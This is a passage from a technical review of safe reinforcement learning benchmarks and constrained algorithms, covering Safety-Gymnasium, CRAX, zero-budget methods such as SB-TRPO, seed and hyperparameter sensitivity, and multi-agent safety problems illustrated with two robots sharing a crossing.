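Safety Gym runs on mujoco-py, a package that connects Python programs to the MuJoCo physics simulator. The package's developers stopped updating it after 2021, and conflicting software versions made the benchmark hard to install. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt it directly on MuJoCo as *Safety-Gymnasium*, which installs with one command and has become the usual benchmark for safe exploration methods.

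### What Safety-Gymnasium added

Ji and colleagues kept the Point, Car and Doggo robots and added two more for single-agent tasks. Racecar handles like a real car, so the agent sets the speed of the rear wheels and the steering angle of the front wheels. Ant has four legs and eight motors.

Goal, Button and Push carried over too, alongside three new tasks. In Run, the robot crosses to the far side of the map. In Circle, it earns reward for moving quickly around a ring, but parts of the ring lie outside a boundary, and crossing that boundary incurs a cost. In Velocity, a simulated body earns reward for running forward, and every time step above a speed limit incurs a cost of 1.

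The velocity tasks were much easier than the navigation tasks. On the velocity tasks, PPO-Lagrangian incurred 98% less cost than PPO but earned 45% less reward, and the constrained methods differed little in return. Results on the navigation tasks varied far more, which Ji and colleagues attributed to the random changes in obstacle positions every episode.

Safety Gym could produce camera images, but only of simple geometric shapes. Safety-Gymnasium adds construction sites and racetracks, with colour images that can include depth. In one task, the robot has to operate machines on a construction site while keeping clear of other robots.

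GUARD, another suite from 2023, lets researchers combine a wide range of robots, tasks and constraints. Safe-control-gym lets them disturb a robot's commands, state or mass to test whether a controller still respects its limits when the robot doesn't behave as expected. SafeOR-Gym (2025) applies the same constrained methods to practical planning problems from operations research instead of robots.

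### The same algorithm in two programs

Ji and colleagues also released SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms, and used it to retest many of the older methods. In the 2019 experiments, Doggo had exceeded the cost budget by more under CPO than under PPO. In SafePO's version of DoggoGoal1, CPO had a cost of 12.4, well within the budget of 25, and a return of 12.73, about 30% of the return from PPO, which ignores cost.

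The results were different on the more crowded DoggoGoal2. All eight constrained methods met the budget, seven of them with a cost of exactly zero, but none had a return above 0.28, compared with 42 for PPO. Judged by final cost alone, the methods would appear to have succeeded despite these low returns.

CPO's improvement on Doggo may come more from the implementation than from the algorithm. Ji and colleagues compared SafePO with older code for the same methods, and the differences are large. In PointGoal1, OpenAI's PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the budget, with a cost of 0.77 times the limit, while SafePO's version exceeded it, with a cost of 1.5 times the limit and a lower return. In CarButton1, the original FOCOPS code got about half of PPO's return with a cost of six times the budget, while SafePO's version got almost no return with a cost of 1.2 times the budget. Some of this may be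 luck, because the comparison used few seeds, and measuring how much would take many more training runs than most researchers could afford in 2023.

### CRAX

*CRAX*, released in June 2026, makes those runs practical by doing both the simulation and the learning on a graphics processor. On the same hardware, Safety-Gymnasium peaked at between 3,000 and 20,000 steps per second, depending on the task, while CRAX reached about 340,000 on the slowest of the three tasks compared and around a million on the other two. The researchers completed their full evaluation in two weeks on one processor, and they estimate that it would have taken close to a year with Safety-Gymnasium.

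Its eight tasks each come in three levels of difficulty:

| Task | What the robot has to do | What incurs cost | Levels 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | Reach a series of targets | Entering or hitting hazards | 12, 16 and 20 hazards |
| Point Push | Push a block to a target | Entering or hitting hazards | Target still, slow and fast |
| Point Circle | Circle a point quickly | Leaving the boundary or entering hazards | Shrinking boundary with 0, 1 and 2 hazards |
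| Reacher Reach | Touch a target with a jointed arm | Any part of the arm crossing a hazard | 4, 7 and 10 hazards |
| Walker Pathway | Walk along a path on two legs | Stepping in a hazard, or falling | Gaps of up to 6, 4 and 2 metres between hazards |
| Humanoid Velocity | Run forward | Exceeding a speed limit | 1.41, 1.06 and 0.71 metres per second |
| Humanoid Height | Move forward under a low ceiling | Rising above a height limit | 1.30, 1.15 and 1.00 metres |
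| Spider Lift | Walk on some of its six legs | Touching the floor with a forbidden foot | 2, 3 and 4 forbidden feet |

The researchers tested PPO as a reference and seven constrained methods: the Lagrangian method, its PID version, Sauté RL, P3O, FOCOPS, CRPO and PPOCost, which subtracts cost from reward at a fixed weight of 1. Each agent trained for 500 million steps, with ten seeds per combination of method, task and level. A method counted as safe on a task if its average final cost was below 25, and the safe method with the highest return won the task. With eight tasks at three levels each, there were 24 contests.

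| Method | Safe | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 96% | 2 |
| FOCOPS | 83% | 6 |
| PID Lagrangian | 79% | 1 |
| P3O | 71% | 8 |
| CRPO | 58% | 3 |
| PPOCost | 50% | 1 |
| Sauté RL | 25% | 1 |
| PPO | 12% | 2 |

PPO-Lagrangian was the safest method by this count, but its return was often low. At level 2 of Point Goal, its return was 16.7 and its cost was less than a third of the budget. P3O had a return of 64.1 on the same task, with a cost of 23.4.

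The 71% figure makes P3O look more dangerous than it was. In its seven failures, its cost was between 25.2 and 29.0. Sauté RL's failures include a cost of 480.5 on Humanoid Velocity, which the table counts the same as a cost of 25.2. The strict cutoff also penalizes any method that uses its whole budget, as the best policy in a CMDP usually does. An agent that aims for a cost of 25 will end up slightly over about half the time by chance. At level 3 of Point Circle, CRPO had the highest return among the near misses, but its cost was 25.3, so FOCOPS won.

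Some wins mean very little. P3O won level 3 of Spider Lift with a return of 0.1, while PPO earned 15.6 by using the forbidden feet. The methods that stayed safe at that level had all barely learned to walk. PPO's two wins came on Humanoid Height and Walker Pathway, at levels where even an agent that ignored cost stayed under the budget of 25, so those results measured walking ability.

FOCOPS did well with the Point robot and the arm but barely got the walking robots to move. On level 1 of Humanoid Velocity, it earned a reward of 228, compared with 2,443 for PPO-Lagrangian. Several of its safe results therefore come from robots that ran too slowly to exceed the speed limit.

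PPO is also a poor guide to the return an agent could earn by ignoring safety. At level 2 of Point Goal, it earned 30.0, less than half of what FOCOPS and P3O earned within the budget. A well-trained unconstrained agent should do at least as well as a constrained one, so PPO must have learned the task badly. Safety Gym's normalised scores divide by PPO's return, so they are unreliable wherever PPO underperforms.

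### How many runs a comparison needs

To measure how much luck affects such results, the CRAX researchers trained every method with 20 random seeds on each level 1 task, then calculated how wide the 95% confidence interval would have been with fewer seeds. It would have been about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. Adding more seeds narrowed it only slightly.

If an agent averages 50 over three seeds, the interval typically runs from 30 to 70, so another agent that scores 60 may well be no better. In training plots with three seeds, the methods' intervals overlapped for most of the run, and it was impossible to tell which method was ahead.

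A narrow interval doesn't always mean the estimate is reliable. On Point Push and Reacher Reach, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to give similar results and later ones did not. The number of seeds needed depends heavily on the task. With ten seeds, the interval was about 5% of the mean on Point Goal and Point Circle but about 30% on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway, where an agent sometimes fails to learn anything useful.

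Ray and colleagues used three seeds per environment in 2019. CRAX's tasks differ from Safety Gym's, so its percentages don't apply exactly, but they are a reason to distrust any ranking from a single Safety Gym environment unless the gap between algorithms is very wide.

The averages over all 18 environments are more reliable. If chance errors are independent and of similar size, averaging over 18 environments divides them by √18, or about 4.2, which reduces a 40% error to roughly 9%. An error of that size cannot explain why CPO's violations were so much larger than those of the Lagrangian methods. It probably doesn't explain why TRPO-Lagrangian had a higher return than PPO-Lagrangian either. But all runs of a method used the same settings, and running more seeds would not show how the method performs with other settings.

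### One setting reverses a ranking

The CRAX researchers tested this on three of their tasks by changing one setting at a time. The most striking result involves PPO's clip, which limits how far an update is encouraged to change the probability of an action. It has nothing to do with safety in particular, and the main comparison had used a value of 0.3. These are the returns on level 1 of Point Push:

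| Method | Clip 0.3 | Clip 0.2 | Clip 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.3 | 74.7 | 81.2 |
| PID Lagrangian | 31.4 | 75.3 | 81.4 |
| P3O | 34.0 | 66.7 | 82.1 |

FOCOPS, which has no clip, earned 50.3 with its standard settings. That was above all three of the other methods when their clip was 0.3 and fell below all three when it was 0.1. Another generic setting, which rewards the policy for varying its actions, had a similar effect. Raising it from 0.005 to 0.02 lifted the other three methods to between 70 and 75 but dropped FOCOPS to 29.3.

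These tests used only three seeds each, on one of the noisiest tasks. With its standard settings, the PID method averaged 31.4 in this test, 20.8 in another three-seed test that trained for longer, and 17.2 over the ten seeds of the main comparison. But three methods all rose from about 30 to about 81, with most of the gain already visible at 0.2, and that is hard to attribute to chance.

FOCOPS won Point Push at all three levels of the main comparison. At level 1, at least, the result seems to depend more on the setting of 0.3 than on FOCOPS itself. The older rankings may have the same problem, because Ray and colleagues tuned their algorithms by hand, and a method that looked weak in 2019 may only have had a poor setting.

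Cost was much less sensitive to the choice of settings than return was. On Point Goal and Point Push, the two Lagrangian methods and FOCOPS stayed within about 1.5 of the budget in all but one of the configurations tested. This makes sense because these methods keep adjusting the weight on cost until the agent reaches the limit, whatever the other settings are. Their safety results are therefore more reliable than their ranking by return.

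Sauté RL is the exception. It discounts the costs it subtracts from the agent's remaining budget, and its results depend heavily on the discount factor. On Point Goal, raising the factor from 0.95 to 0.999 cut the cost from 99.8 to 0.2 and the return from 36.9 to −0.6. Its 25% in the main table could be due to a poor choice of this one setting.

### Learning from camera images

In most of these experiments, the agent receives a list of numbers. The CRAX researchers also trained PPO, PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and FOCOPS on 64-by-64-pixel images, taken either from a camera on the robot or from an external camera pointed at it.

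On five of the eight tasks, no method learned anything meaningful from images, not even PPO, which had no safety constraint. On the other three, all with the Point robot, every method earned less return with the robot's own camera than with the usual readings, and even less with the outside camera. With the outside camera, no method learned to push the block. The agents also had more trouble staying within the budget.

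Part of the difficulty is probably that the agent saw only one image at a time. A single image doesn't show how fast a leg is swinging, whereas the walking robots' usual readings include the speed of every joint.

The CRAX paper calls safe learning from pixels an open challenge in the benchmark, but its experiments did not include methods that learn a world model. Two such methods, LAMBDA and SafeDreamer, have done much better from camera images on other benchmarks. It is unknown whether either could learn CRAX's walking tasks.

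### Requiring no violations at all

In December 2025, Wagner and colleagues, who reject positive budgets for catastrophic harms, proposed SB-TRPO, an algorithm for a budget of zero.

Existing methods work poorly with a cost budget of zero. In Lagrangian methods, the multiplier can never decrease because cost can't fall below zero, so an agent that incurs high cost early may be penalized heavily for the rest of training. In CPO, every update is a recovery step that ignores reward until the agent reaches zero cost.

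Suppose a robot earns reward only by entering a corridor, where one lane is clear and the other runs through a hazard. At first it picks lanes at random. The quickest way to reduce cost involves entering the corridor less often, so CPO never learns to enter it more, although entering and staying in the clear lane would be safe and earn reward.

SB-TRPO asks for less at each update. Let *Cₖ* be the current policy's expected cost and *C*\*ₖ the lowest expected cost of any policy inside the trust region. The algorithm looks for the policy in that region that

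maximises E[*R*] subject to E[*C*] ≤ *Cₖ* − β(*Cₖ* − *C*\*ₖ).

Wagner and colleagues set β, the share of the possible cost reduction that each update must achieve, to 0.75. If the current cost is 50 and the lowest within reach is 40, the new policy's cost may be at most 42.5. The rest of the permitted change can be used to increase return. This gives the robot at the corridor room to learn which lane to use before it stops trying the corridor. With β at 1, the rule is essentially CPO with a budget of zero.

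In practice, the algorithm calculates two steps, one that is best for return and one that is best for cost, and takes a weighted average. Suppose the return step would raise cost by 2 and the cost step would lower it by 8. The update must lower cost by at least 0.75 × 8 = 6, so the cost step gets a weight of 0.8 and the return step 0.2, which changes cost by 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 8 = −6.

Wagner and colleagues prove that, in problems with finitely many states and actions, the ideal version of this rule approaches the lowest achievable cost. If β is below 1, it also approaches the highest return available at that cost. The practical version has a weaker guarantee, which covers only small steps with exact gradients.

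They also changed the performance measures. Safety probability is the share of episodes with no violation, and safe reward is the average return when every episode with a violation counts as zero. A robot with 25 unsafe steps in every episode has a safety probability of 0%, while one with 1,000 unsafe steps in one episode out of 40 has 97.5%. Expected cost is the same for both, because each averages 25 unsafe steps per episode. Safety probability distinguishes them, but it doesn't reflect how bad the one bad episode is.

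The tests used seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with the navigation tasks at level 2, and five seeds per method. Ten older methods took part, all with a budget of zero. These are some of the results for PointGoal2:

| Method | Episodes without a violation | Safe reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 1.6 | 18 |
| CPO | 86% | −1.3 | 9.3 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 79% | 0.09 | 17 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 47% | 1.3 | 42 |
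| FOCOPS | 34% | 2.2 | 88 |

CPO was safer than SB-TRPO but failed at the task. Its return was negative, which in a Goal task means that the robot moved away from its targets more than towards them. In videos of the similar CarGoal2 task, Wagner and colleagues saw CPO's robot stay out of the area containing the targets and hazards.

SB-TRPO's average cost of 18 would pass Safety Gym's test comfortably. Yet it violated the constraint in almost a third of its episodes, and those episodes had an average cost of about 56. If a single violation is catastrophic, an agent with a 68% chance of a clean episode has about a 2% chance of completing ten episodes without a catastrophe.

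It did far better on easier tasks, with 99% clean episodes in CarCircle2 and 98% or more on both Velocity tasks. Wagner and colleagues blame the gap partly on the cost signal, which stays at zero until the robot touches something and so doesn't register near misses. They recommend adding safeguards when the agent is deployed.

SB-TRPO's lead over the other methods is less certain. Wagner and colleagues chose its β after trying several values but ran the older methods with SafePO's default settings, and CRAX shows how much a default can matter. Wagner and colleagues also tried four of the older methods with a budget of 15. At that budget in PointGoal2, RCPO had 71% clean episodes and a safe reward of 1.0, and C-TRPO, a relative of CPO, had 66% and 1.2. Both results are close to SB-TRPO's, given how much results varied across seeds.

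### Who chooses the budget?

The same change made the results much less safe on a task where a simulated swimmer must stay below a speed limit. C-TRPO completed 97% of episodes without a violation when the budget was zero, but fewer than 1% when it was 15, because the larger budget allowed the swimmer to speed for a few steps in every episode. Wagner and colleagues conclude that using a positive budget confuses a statement of what is safe with a setting that researchers adjust to get good results.

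Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, defend adjusting the cost budget for each task. Their comparison included agents that infer a safety limit from judgments about which behaviour is better, and an ordinary PPO-Lagrangian agent that received the true costs. They set the budget at 20 for Goal, 35 for Push and 40 for Button, arguing that a single budget would be too loose to matter on the easy tasks and too tight to allow any progress on the hard ones.

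To check, Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with a budget of 20 everywhere. PPO-Lagrangian's return fell from 4.77 to 1.81 on Push and from 8.96 to 2.62 on Button, and the other methods' returns were no higher than about 2. The three best returns on Push were between 1.77 and 1.90, too close to rank the methods. Li and colleagues write that this made the methods' capabilities "indistinguishable", which is too strong, because one method still exceeded the budget on both tasks, with a cost of 28.2 on Push, and another had a clearly lower return than the rest.

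These agents learned little under a budget of 20, but the experiment doesn't show that the tasks are impossible under that budget. LAMBDA met a budget of 25 in PointButton1 without losing return, so a better agent may do well under a limit that keeps PPO-Lagrangian from learning much.

Both sides have a point, because they use the budget for different purposes. Comparing algorithms requires a budget at which they differ, but anyone claiming that a robot is safe has to base the budget on the harm the robot could do, and can't raise it from 20 to 40 because the robot failed to learn at 20.

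The choice of cost budget also affects how much return an agent appears to give up for safety. In the CRAX experiments, PPO-Lagrangian's return fell much more when its budget went from 25 to 15 than it rose when the budget went from 25 to 35. For the best possible policies, the loss is always at least as large as the gain. A robot with a budget of 25 could toss a coin before each episode and follow either the best policy for 15 or the best policy for 35. Its expected cost would be at most 25 and its expected return would be halfway between the two, so the best policy for 25 must do at least that well.

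### From safe training to safe results

Ray and colleagues used the cost rate to count harm during training. Later work has mostly moved that harm out of the main results.

Ji and colleagues examined how cost varied during training. PPO-Lagrangian swung between very safe and very unsafe more than CPO did, and PID control reduced the time it spent far over the cost limit. But their main tables give only return and cost at evaluation. Wagner and colleagues set harm during training aside, which is fair for an agent that learns in a simulator and then stops learning. As a result, a benchmark built for safe exploration is now often used to test how agents behave after training.

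CRAX's main table likewise covers only final policies, but an appendix reports the harm during training for four of the methods at level 1. P3O, which won the most contests, learned fastest on average but also exceeded the budget by the most during training on every task except Point Circle. On Humanoid Velocity, its average excess was larger than the budget itself. An episode lasts at most 2,000 steps, so the 500 million training steps contain at least 250,000 episodes, and the total excess comes to more than 6 million units of cost. The PID method exceeded the budget by less than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either did, an advantage that the final scores don't show.

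Another CRAX experiment makes sense only if harm during training does not matter. The researchers trained PPO on the hardest level without a constraint for half the available steps, then continued training its network with a constrained method for the other half. This helped on Walker Pathway, where the agents had otherwise been too cautious. On Reacher Reach, every method except FOCOPS was still over the budget at the end.

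Fast simulators have the same effect because they make long training runs practical. An agent that kept exactly to a budget of 25 per episode throughout CRAX's 500 million steps of Point Goal would incur a total cost of 12.5 million, 50 times the total for Point and Car in 2019, and nobody could run a physical robot that way.

Wendl and colleagues, who did train on a physical robot, reported the highest cost SOOPER reached at any point during learning. By that measure, a single unsafe policy during training counts against an agent even if its final policy is perfect.

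## What is missing when only one agent learns

In Safety Gym and CRAX, one agent learns and everything around it follows fixed rules. A working robot may share its floor with other robots that are also learning. Even if each robot stays within a limit by its own calculation, the group can still exceed it.

Suppose two delivery robots use a crossing wide enough for only one, and the probability that both are in it in any given minute must not exceed 0.1. Each robot enters with probability 0.2 per minute, independently of the other, so they meet with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Each robot finds that it could make more deliveries by entering more often, and that 0.5 would be safe, since 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. This holds as long as the other robot stays at 0.2. But both robots move to 0.5, which raises the probability that they meet to 0.25, well above the limit.

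At the next update, each robot finds the risk too high. With the other at 0.5, the highest permitted rate is 0.2, so both drop back to 0.2. The risk is then below the limit, so both rise again. They can alternate like this for ever, with an average risk of 0.145. The swings resemble those of a Lagrangian method, although here neither robot misjudges the cost or reacts late. Each solves its own problem exactly, but the other robot's update changes that problem.

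### Four difficulties at one crossing

When other agents are also learning, their updates change the environment. Safety Gym's moving obstacles, the gremlins, drive in the same circles whatever the agent has learned, so more data about them is always useful. After 10,000 minutes at the crossing, a robot may know another learning robot's entry rate to within one percentage point, but that estimate may be badly wrong after the other robot's next update. This undermines guarantees that hold for a single learner. For example, Oh and colleagues' theorem about safety filters requires the environment to respond in the same way throughout training.

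A robot could assume the worst instead, as a shield does. The other robot might enter at any time, so the only safe action is to stay out. If both robots have such a shield, neither ever crosses.

A violation also has several causes. When the robots meet, either could have prevented the violation by waiting. A cost of 1 for the team doesn't show which of them should change, or by how much.

Somebody also has to divide the budget between the robots. Entry rates of 0.316 each satisfy the limit, and so do 0.5 and 0.2, or 1 and 0.1. The last pair gives the most crossings in total, 1.1 a minute against 0.63 for equal rates, but nearly all of them go to one robot. A traffic light could reach the same total fairly by admitting both robots in 10% of minutes and one of them, chosen by a fair coin, in the rest, so that each crosses in 55% of minutes. Robots that choose independently can't do this because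 they have no common signal. The division has to change when the group grows. If two robots each enter at a rate of 0.2 and a third joins at the same rate, the probability that at least two meet rises to 0.104, which is over the limit even though the first two haven't changed their behavior.

Finally, one agent may exploit another's caution. If one robot ignores the cost and enters every minute, a robot that keeps the pair within the limit has to lower its entry rate to 0.1. The careless robot then makes five times as many crossings as before and the careful one makes half as many, while the safety record still looks fine. If different companies own the robots, each has a reason to make its own robot careless. If both do so, the robots meet every minute.

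### Updating agents in turn

In *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021) mention a similar case, in which two cars cross an unprotected junction unaware of each other. They extended constrained policy optimization (CPO) and the Lagrangian method to groups of agents, modeled as a constrained Markov game in which all agents share one reward but each has its own costs and budgets.

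In this model, an agent's cost at each step depends on the state and its own action. Other agents can raise that cost only at later steps, by changing the state. Gu and colleagues give the example of a car that runs a red light. The other cars may not endanger any pedestrians at that moment, but the traffic that builds up might soon endanger them. The crossing fits the model if the cost is incurred one step after the robots enter, when the state records that both are there.

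Taking turns would stop the robots from overshooting together. The first robot rises to 0.5. The second then plans against a robot at 0.5 and stays at 0.2. This leaves the risk at exactly 0.1, so neither can enter more often without breaking the limit. The method doesn't make the split fair, since whichever robot goes first keeps the larger share.

Gu and colleagues' first algorithm, MACPO, updates the agents one at a time, in a new random order each round. Each agent estimates the return using the updated policies of the agents before it. In the theoretical version, each agent also lowers its cost limit by a worst-case estimate of how much the earlier agents' updates could add to that cost, and it limits how far its own policy can change. Gu and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the return never falls and every joint policy stays within all the cost limits.

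The practical version limits the average change in a policy instead of the largest change in any state, and it uses the same kinds of approximation as CPO. It also leaves out the deduction, so each agent's cost estimate assumes that the others still behave as they did before the round. Suppose both robots enter at a rate of 0.3, for a risk of 0.09. Each calculates that it can raise its rate to 0.333 without exceeding the limit of 0.1, but if both do, the risk is 0.111. The guarantee therefore no longer holds, although small steps keep the excess small.

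The second algorithm, MAPPO-Lagrangian, gives each agent a multiplier for each of its costs and uses PPO's update rule. According to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), it takes less computing time than MACPO on most of the harder tasks, but it does not guarantee hard constraints.

Gu and colleagues tested MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian with five seeds on two sets of simulated tasks. In one, several agents each control some of the joints of a single robot, which has to move without touching unsafe areas. In the other, two robot arms fit a peg into a hole. Both algorithms started with unsafe policies but soon brought costs to about zero and kept them there, while three methods that ignore cost continued to break the limits. MACPO's costs fell more steadily, and MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward. On the difficult Ant tasks, MAPPO-Lagrangian even earned more than MAPPO,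 a multi-agent version of PPO that ignores cost.

### Several agents in one body

Safety-Gymnasium's eight multi-agent velocity tasks also divide one robot among several agents. In one of them, two agents control four joints each of the four-legged Ant. All the agents share the reward for running and the cost of speeding. These are some of the returns that Ji and colleagues measured with a budget of 25, with the costs in brackets:

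| Task | MAPPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | MACPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, two agents | 4,260 (894) | 2,423 (0) | 2,169 (3.4) |
| HalfCheetah, two agents | 5,058 (976) | 1,751 (0.3) | 2,470 (32.1) |
| HalfCheetah, six agents | 5,062 (981) | 1,439 (0.6) | 1,831 (9.3) |
| Walker, two agents | 2,691 (575) | 1,619 (0.3) | 714 (30.2) |
| Swimmer, two agents | 40 (102) | 28 (60) | −4 (21) |

Across the eight tasks, MAPPO-Lagrangian stayed within the budget on seven and MACPO on four. As in the 2019 tests of single agents, the algorithm with a theoretical guarantee did worse at staying within the budget. But MAPPO-Lagrangian was too cautious. On six tasks its cost was below 1, so it left almost the whole budget unused, and its return was only 28% to 60% of MAPPO's.

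These tasks test whether agents can coordinate their movements, which is hard, but they contain little of what goes wrong at the crossing. A robot's legs all break the speed limit together, and no leg benefits when another slows down. Ji and colleagues also include a task in which one robotic hand throws a ball to another, but its cost comes from bending a forefinger too far, so it also barely tests whether agents get in each other's way.

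The MultiGoal tasks come closer because their agents move around a shared space. Patel and Truong (2026), in *Co2PO*, trained five methods on three of these tasks for 3 million steps, with a budget of 25 and three seeds. On the easiest task, no method incurred any cost. On the other two, every method exceeded the budget in every evaluation episode, with average final costs between 47 and 87. HAPPO, which ignores cost, did best on the first of those two, with a return of 8.84 and a cost of 47, compared with 1.93 and 56 for MAPPO-Lagrangian. The constrained methods had lower returns on this task and were no safer. Longer training might help, since even the simple Point robot was trained for 10 million steps in 2019.

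Patel and Truong's own method lets agents warn each other. Each agent predicts whether it is about to incur a cost and, if the risk is high enough, posts a short message on a shared blackboard with a summary of its state, its intended movement and a signal that it may yield. On four velocity tasks, the best policies that met the budget earned about 7% more return than MAPPO-Lagrangian's. But the average cost peaked between 126 and 154 during training, compared with 3 or 4 for MAPPO-Lagrangian, and 29% to 45% of evaluation episodes exceeded the budget, while none of MAPPO-Lagrangian's did. Patel and Truong say they aim for a safe final policy and accept violations on the way. For safe exploration, the extra return does not justify that much more harm.

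### Dividing the blame

*SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) describes three robots that push a large package towards an obstacle. One robot should push sideways while the other two keep pushing forward. If all three receive the same penalty for hitting the obstacle, all three change course, their corrections conflict, and the package gets stuck.

The method divides each cost among the robots according to how much each one influenced it. It uses a differentiable simulator to calculate how much a small change in each robot's action would have changed the violation, including delayed effects. Suppose a collision adds a cost of 6, and the three robots' influences are in the ratio 4 : 1 : 1. The robots then receive costs of 12, 3 and 3, which still average 6. The team's multiplier still responds to the undivided cost, so the division changes what each robot learns but not the limit.

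They compared this method with three others, using six seeds and 500 test episodes per seed. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the package reached its goal without touching an obstacle:

| Obstacles | SafeDiSTL | MAPPO-Lagrangian | MAPPO | MACPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.6 | 7.0 | 8.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 16.2 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0 |

Dividing the blame helped when there was one obstacle. SafeDiSTL avoided contact in 82% of episodes, against 33% for MAPPO-Lagrangian. With three obstacles, this advantage disappeared, and SafeDiSTL avoided contact in 17% of episodes, slightly fewer than MAPPO-Lagrangian's 21%.

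SafeDiSTL did better at controlling traffic. Six agents each decided how many cars could leave their district for a central one, which becomes congested above about 8,800 vehicles. All three constrained methods almost eliminated the overcrowding. SafeDiSTL completed 71% as many trips as MAPPO, compared with 48% for MACPO and 43% for MAPPO-Lagrangian.

An agent's influence on a risk differs from its fault for it. At the crossing, suppose one robot enters at a rate of 0.5 and the other at 0.2. Raising the first robot's rate by 0.01 adds 0.002 to the risk, but raising the second's by 0.01 adds 0.005, because the first robot is there more often. Assigning blame in proportion to influence would therefore put 71% of the cost on the more cautious robot. This is sensible for a team with a common reward, because the risk falls most when the cautious robot gives up a crossing, but between competitors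 it would reward recklessness. Zheng and colleagues also point out that their measure captures the size of an influence but not its direction, so a robot that was steering the package away from the obstacle can receive as much blame as one that was pushing it in.

### Fewer real mistakes for a team

A world model can reduce the harm done while training a team, as it does for a single agent. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) trained teams mostly on experience simulated by a learned model, with one multiplier for the whole team's cost. Their main tests were battles in the video game StarCraft, where each unit is an agent and the cost is the number of allied units lost.

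After 100,000 real steps, the CA-MAMBA method had a lower cost than both MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian in 23 of 24 combinations of battle and cost limit, and it won more often in 22. In the median case, MAPPO-Lagrangian needed ten to twenty times as many real steps to match it, which is a large difference if every real step can do harm. However, CA-MAMBA met only five of the twelve cost limits that allowed some casualties and none of those that allowed zero.

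The model also underestimated the team's cost in 17 of 18 runs, by about a third in the two settings where Shmueli and Shperberg give a figure. They therefore adjusted the multiplier using the cost from real battles, whereas one version of SafeDreamer uses imagined cost.

Setting the multiplier too high was worse than setting it to zero. In a battle of eight units against eight, agents with a fixed multiplier of 5 avoided combat and never won. The cost also counts surviving units if the enemy survives, so these agents incurred the maximum cost of 8, compared with 5.28 for a multiplier of zero and 1.75 for a multiplier of 1.

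The opponents in these battles follow a script. Like gremlins, they never learn that a cautious team will retreat.

### Does safety research concentrate too much on single agents?

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, argue that much technical work on catastrophic risks from AI assumes one person, or one unified institution, giving tasks to one AI system. They don't expect this to last, because once a powerful system exists, its makers will have reasons to sell copies, competitors will have reasons to imitate it, and outsiders will want a share of control.

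They separate the benefits of research from the benefits of deployment. Research on making one system behave well helps later research on several systems. Releasing many such systems can still do harm if nobody has studied how they interact. Their historical example is the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which arose from automated trading by competing parties.

Optimists might expect people to manage these interactions through treaties and institutions. Critch and Krueger acknowledge this view, citing the Montreal Protocol, which banned the production of CFCs 14 years after scientists discovered the damage to the ozone layer. They argue for technical preparation in case the optimists are wrong, without trying to settle which view is right.

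The complaint has become common since then. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) says that the "vast majority" of safety research has considered a single AI system, and warns that even capable, aligned agents with very similar objectives can produce disastrous outcomes together. The two robots at the crossing are a small example, since they have the same task and the same limit. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) looked for themes that could connect research on AI safety with research on AI ethics. The rarest theme, taken up by only six papers across the two fields, was that individual safety does not establish collective safety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises organisations that deploy several agents to test how they interact, even if each has passed its own safety evaluation.

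The main reply is that single agents have to come first. Critch and Krueger themselves call aligning one system with one person's interests the "first and simplest prerequisite" for integrating highly intelligent AI into society. *An Outlook on the Opportunities and Challenges of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) likewise treats single-agent work as the foundation to extend, and notes that a single agent's failures tend to stay local. Results in safe exploration partly support this reply. A robot that can't reliably steer around a stationary hazard is unlikely to avoid another robot. In Wagner and colleagues' tests on PointGoal2, SB-TRPO still violated the constraint in almost a third of episodes.

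Single-agent algorithms are also easier to compare, because researchers can run each one in the same environment. When two agents learn, each result also depends on the partner. Comparing ten algorithms takes ten sets of runs if each trains alone, but 55 if each trains with every other and with a copy of itself. CRAX showed that even one set can require many seeds.

These are good reasons to begin with single agents, but a single-agent score is not evidence about a group. Alone at the crossing, a robot could enter every minute and never meet anything. With a partner that always enters at a rate of 0.2, it could enter at 0.5 and pass. Neither test would reveal the risk of 0.25 when both robots have learned to enter at 0.5. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that single-agent evaluations cannot predict failures such as collusion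 or errors that cascade from one agent to the next. A modest first step would be to run each finished policy alongside copies of itself. This needs no further training and would expose the problem at the crossing.

### Rivals, strangers and people

MACPO, Co2PO, SafeDiSTL and CA-MAMBA all assume a cooperative team with one shared reward. Patel and Truong argue that safety failures in such teams often come from poor timing or awareness, even though the agents' incentives agree. That is plausible for a warehouse with one owner, but with several owners the incentives themselves can cause the harm. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) gives the example of individually rational AI agents that, under competitive pressure, rapidly exhaust a shared resource. At the crossing, that resource is the permitted risk of 0.1, and each robot has a reason to use it up before the other.

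The methods also require a shared training process. MACPO needs a coordinator to set the order in which agents update and pass information from one update to the next, and SafeDiSTL needs a simulator that contains every robot. Two rival delivery companies may refuse to share a coordinator or a simulator, and their robots may not encounter each other until they are on the street, after training.

People are harder still to include. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark does not fully cover the safety concerns that arise when people and AI work together. A scripted pedestrian could represent some of these, but real people adapt. Suppose warehouse workers notice that a robot always brakes for them, and gradually stop looking before they step out. The robot has to make more emergency stops, although its policy has not changed. If it then learns to brake a little later, it may hit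 somebody who was relying on its old behaviour. A trial in the robot's first week would miss this danger because the workers would still be looking.

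## What is missing when the costs are given in advance

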